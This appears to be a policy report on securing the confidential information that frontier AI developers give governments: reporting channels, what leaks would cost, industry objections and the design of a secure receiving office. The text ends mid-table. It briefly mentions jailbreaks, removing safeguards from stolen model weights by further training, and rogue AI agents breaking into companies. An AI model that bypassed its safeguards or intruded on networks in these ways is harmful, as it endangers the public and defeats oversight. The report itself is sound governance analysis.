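# Keeping AI companies' confidential reports to government secure

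## What AI companies tell governments and who could misuse it

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) give governments a good deal of unpublished information. They report accidents, describe how they guard their computers and, in some cases, let officials use a model weeks before customers can. Most of these arrangements date from 2023 or later. They mainly concern frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In this report, the "receiving office" is the government unit that developers report to or give access to. It may be a testing laboratory, a state emergency office or an intelligence agency.

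Much of this material is commercially sensitive, meaning that disclosing it would harm the company's competitive position. The term "trade secret" is narrower and covers only information that is not generally known, that is valuable because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. A method for training a better model easily qualifies. An account of an embarrassing failure may not, since it could lose a company customers without containing anything a rival could use in its own products. Legal protection often depends on which category the information falls into. Unlike other property, a trade secret loses its status once the information becomes generally known, no matter who was at fault.

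Some of the information developers report is dangerous for reasons unrelated to competition. For example, a reliable way to make a model help with a cyberattack has no market value to the company that discovers it, but the public has a strong interest in keeping it from criminals.

### The channels in use

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange, usually voluntary, in which both sides learn something. Incident reporting is a formal notice that a particular event triggers, usually because a law or order requires it. The distinction affects how much bargaining power a company has over confidentiality.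 A developer that distrusts a voluntary channel can withhold material, while one under a legal duty can argue only about how much detail to supply.

| Channel | Recipient | What the developer provides | Voluntary or required (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | US Commerce Department | Access to models before and after release, some with reduced safeguards | Voluntary |
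| Executive Order 14409 | Several US agencies | Access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release | Voluntary |
| White House incident demand | White House AI task force | Notice of security incidents and their repair | Described as mandatory; no stated penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | Required |
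| New York's RAISE Act | New York State | Safety incidents | Required from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State of Illinois | Safety incidents | Required from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European AI Office | Serious incidents; documents and model access on request | Required |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Access to models for testing | Voluntary |

The oldest federal channel still in use runs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI may evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards, do related research and run tests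 in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's dangerous capabilities when it refuses their requests. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback.

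Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024 that continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, so all five of the largest American developers now take part. The receiving office, CAISI, is small and unsettled. In May it lacked permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent head. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

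A second federal channel came with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It created the category of covered frontier model, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) applies to models with advanced cyber capabilities, using a classified benchmark. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order calls for confidentiality, protection against insiders and limits on use and disclosure, but it left the details to a later framework. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a law-firm note, pointed out that these details included the safeguards for trade secrets and for model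 weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also suggested that participation might prove close to compulsory in practice because of how a refusal would look.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials finished the framework in August and showed it only to the participating companies, which agreed to it. Outsiders know about its protections only from unnamed people briefed on the White House meetings about it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites them as saying that the models would sit in high-security environments, that the government would limit which employees could access them, and that detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several agencies would conduct the review. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to public release instead of early versions, which shortens the time in which a leak could do commercial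 damage. The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download.

In the autumn, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A developer outside the arrangement therefore cannot compare the promised protections with its own.

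The newest federal demand came after Anthropic told the State Department in October 2026 that a model under test had accidentally submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then declared that all AI companies must disclose and repair such incidents, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force called this a national security obligation, but its statement named no means of enforcement and no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It is not yet clear whether a company could safely ignore the demand.

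State laws are firmer. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Under the law, as *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes it, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act is similar, but its ordinary deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours.

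Illinois's SB 315 builds on the same template, requiring reports of significant safety incidents and adding a yearly audit by an independent third party. The audit requirement starts only in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), and penalties reach $3 million for repeated violations.

European reports are the most detailed. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to help them comply with the AI Act, sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten for a death. Developers then send interim reports at least every four weeks until they resolve the matter. The final report must analyse the root cause and describe the chain of events. Kodama and Chen point out that, according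 to the European Commission's guidelines, developers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, may face more requests for information and model access because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. Enforcement was due to begin in August 2026.

People outside both the companies and government also hold this material. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, in which they agreed to embed outside experts in their work and let them raise the alarm. In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (Reuters, 2026). A company worried about leaks has to consider these people as well as officials.

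### What a leak would cost, by type of information

The damage from a leak depends on who obtains the information and whether the company can repair the harm afterwards. Across the material companies share, that harm ranges from almost none to irreparable.

Company details and published policies are the least sensitive information. SB 53 requires large developers to post a "frontier AI framework" on their websites, describing how they assess catastrophic risk and protect model weights, so an official who lost a copy would reveal nothing new. Criminals could use the names and phone numbers of security staff to write convincing fake messages, but warning employees removes most of that risk.

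Test results and incident reports are more sensitive, and rival companies are the most likely to benefit from a leak. They could use a poor safety score in sales pitches against the company that received it, and a strong score on an unreleased model would show them what they will soon have to match. Lawyers and regulators might also use a leaked incident report, since California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" when participants fear penalties, liability or competitive harm. Most of this damage is temporary, because a test result matters less once the next model appears and a company can recover from bad press. Root-cause analyses are an exception, because they explain exactly how something went wrong and someone could use them to repeat the event. The California summaries carry a different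 risk, because they could reveal a model that a company uses internally but has not announced.

Criminals and foreign states, more than rivals, could misuse information about a company's security arrangements and known weaknesses. This information includes jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards), unpatched flaws in the company's network and the names of attackers it has detected. Even a general description can help an attacker. The European Code requires each signatory to define which attackers its security is meant to stop, and the minimum covers insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. A foreign intelligence service that read a company's answer would learn whether the company had prepared for attacks by states. The company can often prevent harm from a leaked flaw by fixing it, but only if it learns of the leak before someone exploits the flaw, and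 it may not learn in time if an intruder reads the file undetected.

Leaking a training method does lasting harm, because a court may award damages but cannot make a rival's engineers forget how a competitor prepared its data or made its training run more efficient. A foreign government could also pass this knowledge to companies in its own country, where a damages award might be worthless. Leaked plans for unreleased models do less lasting harm, since they lose their value when the models launch. Governments ask for little of this material outright through present channels, but testing tends to lead towards it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that companies that join the federal framework will face more probing questions about model architecture and training data.

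Model weights are the most serious case, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the training data or the computers used to train it. A model with a trillion weights, at one or two bytes each, takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The developer cannot switch off the stolen copy, correct its faults or see what people do with it, and a capable user can remove its safeguards with further training. A criminal group might struggle to find the hardware to run a very large model, but a foreign state would not, and a rival developer there could start its next model from the stolen one.

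Live access, in which officials send requests to a model that stays on the company's machines, is easier to control than a copy held by the government, because the developer can log each request and cut the connection. But while the connection is open, someone with enough access could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, and someone using a version without safeguards could get help with an attack. The two forms of access need very different protection, and public records don't show which one the federal channels use. NIST refers to developers who "provide" models to CAISI, and the people who described the August framework spoke of stored models, which suggests that the government sometimes holds copies.

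This order is based on how long the harm lasts. An order based only on public safety would put an unpatched weakness above a training method, because the weakness can hurt people who have never dealt with the company, while leaking the method mostly moves business from one firm to another.

### How information gets out

An outsider may break into the receiving office's computers. The Congressional Research Service notes that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems creates a potential target for malicious actors. An attacker who breaks into an office that tests five developers' models could get secrets from all five, instead of from the one company a break-in at a developer would expose. An official or contractor with access can do the same damage without breaking in. Access logs like those in the August framework help identify such an insider, usually after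 the copying has happened. Staff can also disclose information by mistake, for example by emailing a file to the wrong address or publishing a redacted document in which readers can still copy the text beneath the black bars.

Outsiders can also obtain reports through two legal routes. Anyone, including a competitor, can request an agency's documents under freedom-of-information laws, and the agency must release them unless an exemption allows or requires it to withhold them. The refusal to release papers on the testing framework concerned the government's own documents, so it is not evidence of how officials would treat a company's. The other route is a lawsuit, in which the parties can demand relevant records and a judge may place some of them in the public file. The company's opponent in court may be the government itself. When CAISI announced its agreements in May 2026, Anthropic had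 two unresolved lawsuits arising from a dispute with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware, while also giving the Commerce Department access to its models.

Onward sharing occurs when the office that receives a report passes the information to other agencies, contractors, companies or governments. This is usually lawful and often the reason for reporting, since a warning about a dangerous capability is of little use unless it reaches people who can act on it. CAISI's agreements bring in evaluators from across government, and the August framework spreads the review over several agencies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. Each new holder has its own computers, staff and legal duties, so the receiving office's precautions protect only its own copy.

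Finally, an official who has tested several companies' unreleased models can join one of them and bring a good idea of what the others are building, without copying any files. A move from industry into government has already caused trouble. In spring 2026 the government pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he took charge of CAISI, although he had given up his Anthropic equity to take the post. The reported concern was his ties to Anthropic during its dispute with the administration, not a leak.

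Each of these routes exposes some kinds of information more than others. Records requests and lawsuits mostly expose documents. Departing staff take methods and plans with them, since people can remember these but can't memorize a model's weights. Weights leak when someone copies them, so they can't be stolen from an office that never holds a copy.

People disagree about how to handle these risks. Developers argue that they should share their most sensitive material only after a government has firmly assured them that it will stay secret. Supporters of a secure receiving office reply that governments need the information to protect the public and can keep it safe with separate systems, narrow access and real penalties. Others would leave the secrets with the company and have officials or approved outsiders examine them there, without taking copies. Advocates of openness think that companies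 keep too much secret and that publishing more would leave less to steal.

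## The companies' case: no sharing without firm assurance

The trade bodies representing AI developers accept that governments need some of this information, but they object to their members handing it over before officials have shown how they will protect it.

### Why a promise alone does not satisfy them

Nobody can make a leaked training method secret again, and punishing the official who leaked it does not restore the developer's lead. Developers therefore want protections in place before they submit their reports.

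The gains and losses from reporting also fall on different people. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into the software that runs power stations, and tells the government. Electricity companies can then repair their systems, which makes millions of customers safer. The developer gets only a small part of that benefit, but it would bear nearly all the loss if its account of how the model acquired the skill reached a competitor. The office that receives the report decides how much to spend on protecting it, but would suffer only some embarrassment from a leak.

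A company can usually check a business partner's security. Before storing data with a cloud provider, for example, it can ask for an independent audit and write security terms into the contract, and it can sue or leave if the provider breaks them. A developer that reports to a government office normally has none of these options. It can't have its own testers attack the office's network or interview the staff who will read its reports, and it can't take those reports to a different government.

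An official's promise gives a developer little information about an office's security, because offices with excellent security and offices with poor security would both make it. A developer that cannot tell them apart has to treat each as average, so the well-run office receives fewer reports because of the badly run one. This is why the trade bodies keep asking for details of systems and procedures even after officials have told them that the law makes the information confidential.

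### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical case, a company expects to lose $2 billion if a particular training method leaks. If reporting the method to the government creates a 5% chance of a leak, the expected cost to the company is $100 million. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected cost is $10 million.

Whether the company volunteers a report depends on what it gets in return. It might value the government's expert testing, the goodwill of officials and a lower risk of a disaster involving its own model at a total of $30 million. It would then break even at a 1.5% chance of a leak, which is $30 million divided by the $2 billion loss, so it would refuse at 5% and report at 0.5%.

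| Who holds the report | Chance of a leak | Expected cost | Does the company volunteer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office with weak security | 5% | $100 million | No |
| One office with strong security | 0.5% | $10 million | Yes |
| One office, equally likely to be weak or strong | 2.75% | $55 million | No |
| Five agencies, each with strong security | About 2.5% | About $50 million | No |
| One strong office that keeps the file for ten years, at 0.5% a year | About 4.9% | About $98 million | No |

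In the third row, the office may be strong, but the company can't tell, so it doesn't share. Evidence of good security would change its decision even if the security itself stayed the same. The fourth row shows that when information is shared onward, five careful holders together create about five times the risk of one. The last row somewhat overstates the cost, since few training methods would still be worth $2 billion after ten years. But it explains why companies care about minimisation (collecting only what a task requires and deleting it afterwards).

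The cost of reporting should include only the risk that reporting adds. If the method already has a 20% chance of leaking from the company itself, the cost of reporting to the weak office falls from $100 million to $80 million, because a fifth of the time the secret would get out anyway. Companies with poor security therefore have less to lose by reporting.

The company's refusal can be sensible for its shareholders and bad for everyone else. If the report is worth $300 million to the public, sharing it even with the weak office brings $330 million in total benefits against $100 million in expected losses. The company still refuses, because most of the benefit goes to other people. The government could improve the office until the company is willing to share, or it could make reporting compulsory.

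A company that is legally required to report still has some control over what the report contains. Suppose the company's lawyers can produce a thin version that leaves out the method, so that a leak would cost only $50 million. With the weak office, the thin version cuts the expected cost from $100 million to $2.5 million, saving $97.5 million. With the strong office, it saves $9.75 million. Better security therefore removes nine-tenths of the incentive to submit a thin report, but the regulator still needs a way to detect and penalise omissions. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far below either saving.

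A company may be able to file a thin report without breaking the law. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared European and American rules on models that developers use internally. They found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require summaries of risk assessments but not the test data behind them. Neither law gives the regulator an independent way to verify the summaries. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let the Energy Department demand code, training data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper point out that officials can only request material from companies they know are covered, and they may have no sign that a model used only in-house exists.

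### Evidence that the fear changes behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from interviews. In 2024, researchers designing a system for warning the US government about dangerous AI capabilities consulted 66 experts from government, industry, civil society and academia, seven of them in an initial workshop. They identified a "reporting gap", in which several disincentives could lead companies and outside testers to keep evaluation results from the government. One was companies' concern that what they shared would leak through poor security elsewhere, exposing their intellectual property or trade secrets, or damaging their reputation.

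Other causes of the gap had nothing to do with leaks. A tester who got a model to work out nuclear secrets might commit a crime by receiving them. Employees who wanted to raise concerns lacked legal protection, and there was no obvious office for voluntary reports. Some of this has since changed. SB 53, for example, now protects certain employees who report risks. The researchers described people's reasons for staying silent but did not count the reports that companies had withheld, so their work is better evidence that the fear of leaks exists than of how much information the government misses because of it.

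Kwon and Casper call companies' concerns legitimate, accepting that forced disclosure could expose trade secrets to competitors, or to the public through transparency laws or security breaches. Their evidence is the text of laws and proposals, not the conduct of companies. They do not conclude that governments should accept less information, and they argue that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines have found ways to check companies' claims while protecting the companies' secrets.

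Companies' dealings with one another are more revealing. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, attacks on them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Each was giving information to direct competitors, the firms best placed to profit from it. Before the exchange began, the Forum built legal and technical protections for intellectual property. The agreement covers only those three subjects, and recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. A year later, the Forum reported that its members had strengthened their safeguards as a result, but it was still exploring how to share information with governments.

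This fits the claim that companies share information once they are satisfied with the terms. It also fits a simpler explanation, that members of the pact share information because they receive it in return. A company that reports an incident to a state office may hear nothing back. If getting information back matters more to companies than confidentiality, an office could get fuller reports by sending them useful warnings, even without improving its security.

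Developers also use cautious wording about their dealings with government. The Forum says that a developer "may" choose to brief an agency on a new capability, and it leaves the two sides to agree on what the briefing covers. The word "may" commits nobody to a date or a level of detail, and it lets a company judge the recipient before deciding. This is weak evidence that companies fear leaks, however, because a lawyer who simply wanted to keep the company's options open would choose the same word.

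However, the five largest American developers already let CAISI test models, in some cases before release and with safeguards reduced. Their fears have not stopped them from sharing something quite sensitive, possibly because testing a model reveals what it can do but not how the company trained it. The expected loss is therefore smaller than from sharing a training method. Fear may affect what developers share more than whether they share.

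### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The fullest public record of what companies want in return for reporting comes from a rule that never took effect. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed the rule, which would have required them to report regularly.

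Under the proposal, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would do the same. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover:

- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
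- who owned and held the model weights, and the physical and computer security around them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response;
- anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security.

Companies would have found it harder to keep giving thin answers than under the state laws. If the bureau judged a response incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to submit a better one, and it would have had seven days to answer any request for clarification. A company that stopped such work would still have had to confirm each quarter, for seven more quarters, that it had nothing to report. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if there were 15.

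The answers would have given one office the training plans, test results and security arrangements of every leading American developer. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. In its notice, the bureau promised to treat the material as confidential under defence-production law, but did not describe the computers that would hold the files, say who could open them or set a date for deleting them. Companies, by contrast, would have had to explain their own security in detail. The bureau did recognise the risk of accidental disclosure, and encouraged anyone submitting confidential comments to make the public version by scanning a paper copy instead of redacting a digital one.

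Several trade bodies replied on 11 October, the last day for comments. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which represents nearly 400 companies, described the danger most specifically. It cited recent breaches of information held by government and objected to email, explaining that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email offers little protection because an intruder who gets into the inbox finds both. It suggested an online portal like the one software suppliers already use to submit security declarations to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Wherever the bureau kept the data, SIIA wanted an isolated system with tight access controls and measures to stop anyone copying files out of it. It also wanted the bureau to request only records closely tied to national defence.

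The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) asked the bureau to write its security procedures into the rule, collect less information and find a safer channel than email. SIIA also asked whether the reports would be exempt from disclosure under freedom-of-information requests, and CCIA wanted explicit confirmation in the rule that they were.

The complaint about email was incomplete, because the proposal required email only for the quarterly notices. It left the format of the detailed answers to later instructions, which might have provided something safer. But the notices were sensitive enough to make the complaint fair. A rival could use a list of companies planning a very large training run in the next six months to learn whose next model was coming, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to decide whose network to watch.

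Much of what the trade bodies wrote concerned workload. SIIA and CCIA wanted reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter, and both thought the bureau had badly underestimated the hours required. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer follow-up questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) asked for annual reports only. It listed the staff who would have to contribute, from the engineers who run the computing clusters to the lawyers who support each team. The Chamber mentioned the lawyers to show how much work a report would take, but their involvement can also make a report less candid.

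The Center for Data Innovation is a think tank that favours light regulation of technology. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* criticised the rule without raising secrecy or leaks. It argued that the amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of a model's risk, and that questions about who owns the weights make little sense for open-source projects with many informal contributors. The think tank still saw value in the government knowing more about the industry.

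The proposal was still pending when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The order had required developers to share safety test results with the government before they released risky models, according to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted work on the order's requirements for developers. The trade bodies therefore never learned whether the bureau would have accepted their conditions, and nobody learned whether their members would then have reported more fully. The bureau had already sent out its January 2024 survey, and revoking the order did not delete the answers, so a company that wants firm assurance has to ask what happens to its files after the programme that collected them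 ends.

The White House returned to the subject in June 2026 with an order for a voluntary scheme, which gave developers more bargaining power. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the order as a shift from the administration's hands-off approach. The order directs agencies to create a clearinghouse to review and share information about vulnerabilities, so a developer would also need assurance about the clearinghouse's partners.

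### Telling a real fear from a pretext

Companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate. A developer that would prefer not to reveal a bad test result can say that it is protecting trade secrets, and outsiders cannot easily check the claim without seeing the result. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, warned in its own reply to the Commerce Department that the sensitivity of the data should not become a reason for insufficient reporting. MIRI wanted more reporting than the bureau had proposed, including prompt notice of unplanned training runs. But it agreed with the companies about the danger and thought that some technical insights deserved the same care as weapons designs.

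MIRI's plan for sorting the information also offers a way to test whether a company's fear of leaks is sincere. The plan would give the strongest protection to the methods behind a model, the location of its weights and the details of its security. Selected agencies could see test results, and general information that poses minimal risk would not need strict controls. A company that fears leaks should object most strongly to handing over the methods and hardly at all to the general information. If it objects equally to everything, or most strongly to sharing embarrassing test results, it is probably worried about scrutiny.

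A sincere company should also be able to name the safeguards that would satisfy it, and should report once it has them. SIIA named an isolated system and a portal. The Chamber asked only that reports be confidential, secure and exempt from freedom-of-information requests, which is too general for an official to act on or for anyone to hold the Chamber to later. The proposal lapsed, so no company has had to show that it would report once it had the safeguards it asked for.

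How a company protects the same information internally is harder to fake. Kwon and Casper note that strong security is expensive and slows developers down, so developers facing competition are tempted to accept more risk than they should. A company can't plausibly claim that showing a document to three vetted officials is an unacceptable danger if several hundred employees and contractors can already open it. The claim deserves more weight if only a dozen employees can open the document, on machines with no internet connection.

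Officials can also test whether a company's security concerns are a pretext by offering inspection in place, in which they or approved outsiders examine material on the developer's premises or systems without taking a copy. This removes most of the risk from a break-in at the receiving office, so a company that feared one has good reason to accept. If it still refuses, it is more likely to be worried about what the officials would learn, or remember and repeat.

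That worry isn't always dishonest. Companies may fear penalties or lawsuits, and some developers may also fear political retaliation. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will hold back if joining a voluntary exchange brings new reporting duties. These fears can make a report less detailed, but better security would not address them because they concern what the government may do with information it was meant to receive. A company that presents them as a security problem makes it harder for officials to find out which assurance it needs.

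## The case for reporting to a secure government office

Supporters of a receiving office agree with the companies that a leak can do lasting damage, but they think the answer is to build a better office rather than keep the information out of government. They argue that officials need their own copies because some government work can't wait for a company's permission, and that a small, well-run office could guard those copies at least as well as the companies do.

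### Why officials want their own copies

Each developer sees only its own tests and accidents. If three companies each notice a few accounts trying the same trick on their models, each may dismiss it, while an official who reads all three reports could recognise a single campaign. An official who keeps past reports can also compare them with new ones to detect gradual change. Several experts who advised on the 2024 study of the "reporting gap" warned that small gains in capability add up, and that a government watching only for sudden jumps would miss them.

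Officials can also warn people whom the developer doesn't know or has no reason to call. In a hypothetical scenario by the same researchers, a company reports before release that its model is unusually good at cyberattacks. Federal agencies then work with the company to find weaknesses in power, water and other essential systems, and the operators repair them. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little. The Treasury-led clearinghouse in the White House order of June 2026 has a similar task, which is to confirm software flaws and decide which to repair first. Officials also have classified knowledge, for example about nuclear weapons, that lets them recognise dangerous answers from a model that the company's testers might miss.

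The strongest argument for reporting to a secure government office is speed. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), rogue AI agents broke into real companies in the summer of 2026. In such an emergency, the developer may have lost control of its own network or may be fighting the government in court, and officials who must first ask it for access to its reports lose hours or days. Officials may also have to take drastic action. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials who already have the evidence are better placed to decide whether such an order is necessary and how far it should go.

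These arguments apply to test results, incident reports and known weaknesses, but much less to training methods. An electricity company can repair its software without knowing how the developer trained the model that broke it.

### Two designs

The researchers who described the reporting gap proposed an office called a coordinator. Companies, outside testers and whistleblowers would send it evidence of dangerous capabilities. Its staff would check each report and pass the important ones to groups of agencies, each responsible for one kind of danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company would deal with one office instead of a dozen. The researchers expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies, and estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year. Companies would report their test results, safeguards and use of computing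 power, but not model architecture, training data or training techniques, because a thief could use these to build a competing model.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose sending different information to different recipients. Only government would learn how a company builds its models, including the architecture, data and training objectives. Information about risks, accidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports. Within government, a cybersecurity agency might receive the cyber reports and a biosecurity agency the biological ones. Kolt and colleagues would judge a government recipient by whether it can protect the information, understand it, act on it and do so impartially.

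The two designs differ on whether companies should report their training methods. Kolt, who did this work at Google DeepMind, and his co-authors argue that officials need a deep understanding of the technology to judge its risks, much as aviation regulators inspect new aircraft designs. Under the coordinator design, the government would tell companies outright that it doesn't want such material. The narrower list, without training methods, is the better start for a new office. The office would rarely need a training method to warn defenders, and it could ask for more after showing that it can protect what it has.

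Kolt and colleagues' scheme also does more to protect companies from competitors than from attackers. They would share with rival developers and outside experts, among other things, descriptions of a company's encryption, access controls and patching, and complete reports on thefts of model weights. These are of little use to a competitor but would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, which could look for them at whichever university or company guarded its copy least well.

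### How the office would handle one report

The procedure below shows how a careful office could receive, store and eventually delete a report from the developer described earlier, whose new model can break into the software that runs power stations. Many of the measures appear in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by the nonprofit research organisation RAND on how AI companies could protect their technical know-how. They work equally well for an office that receives such know-how.

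The developer's staff first fill in a form that covers what the model can do, how they tested it and what safeguards they have added. The form doesn't cover how they trained it, and limiting the information collected in this way is the easiest protection in the procedure to apply.

The developer encrypts the report and uploads it to the office's website. The office keeps the decryption key on a separate machine, so an intruder who takes over the website finds only encrypted files. The office can also split the key among several officials so that none of them can open a report alone. An electronic signature confirms that the report came from the developer and lets the office move it to the front of the queue.

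A duty officer transfers the file to a network with no connection to the internet, using a link that carries data in but not out. There the office sorts the contents by sensitivity and stores three parts separately: the warning, which identifies the vulnerable software; the evidence, which shows each step of the model's attack; and the details of the unreleased model. Each part has its own label and list of readers.

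Those lists enforce need-to-know access, the rule that only named people whose task requires a document may open it. The office checks readers' backgrounds before adding them to a list and removes them when they change jobs. An engineer working on the repair would see the warning and some of the evidence, but not the model's release date. The system could require two people to log in together to see the full attack steps, so a dishonest official would need an accomplice.

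The system records each time a reader opens a file and compares this with the reader's habits. If an analyst who usually reads five files a week opens 40 in one evening, the system alerts a security officer. Each reader also gets a slightly different copy, with an invisible watermark or a few changed words, so that the office can trace a leaked passage to one person. The marks discourage copying, but they don't help against a reader who remembers the main idea and repeats it in different words.

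Readers' computers block printing, screenshots and portable drives. The office still has to warn people, so its staff write a new notice for the electricity companies that names the vulnerable software and explains the repair, without mentioning the developer or its model. A second official compares the notice with the original report before it goes out. Some risk remains, because skilled attackers can often work out a flaw by studying the repair.

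Every part of the report has a deletion date. Once the electricity companies have installed the repair, the office can delete the attack steps and keep a one-page summary for later comparisons. US agencies may destroy records only under an approved retention schedule, so the office should get a short one approved before the first report arrives.

If someone breaks in, the office tells the developer which files the intruder could have reached, even before it understands the whole incident. Federal guidelines have given agencies one hour to report a breach to the cybersecurity agency CISA, which suggests fast notice is practical. The proposal for the coordinator suggested written agreements requiring an agency that mishandles a report to notify the coordinator immediately. A developer should ask for a clause that gives it the same notice, because it may need to change passwords, fix a flaw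 or delay a release.

Finally, outsiders check that the office does all this. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American programmes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The programmes worked less well when they were weak in leadership and resources, clear requirements, verification or enforcement. For the riskiest AI developers, the researchers suggested audits, in-person inspections and government teams that try to break in. An office that receives companies' reports needs the same checks, and those companies should see the results. Outsiders cannot tell whether the current federal framework includes any such checks, because its terms are secret.

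### How secure is secure enough?

How secure an office needs to be depends on who might try to steal its files. The most widely used security scale comes from RAND (2024), whose researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about protecting model weights. It has five levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted the scale to protecting methods and ideas. Their version suits a receiving office better because the office would mostly hold documents rather than weights.

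| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of what an office would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Strong logins, encrypted disks, intrusion alarms |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted messages, exit procedures for departing staff |
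| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | Sensitivity labels, watermarks, a ban on portable drives, monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated network, two-person access, shielded rooms, travel rules |
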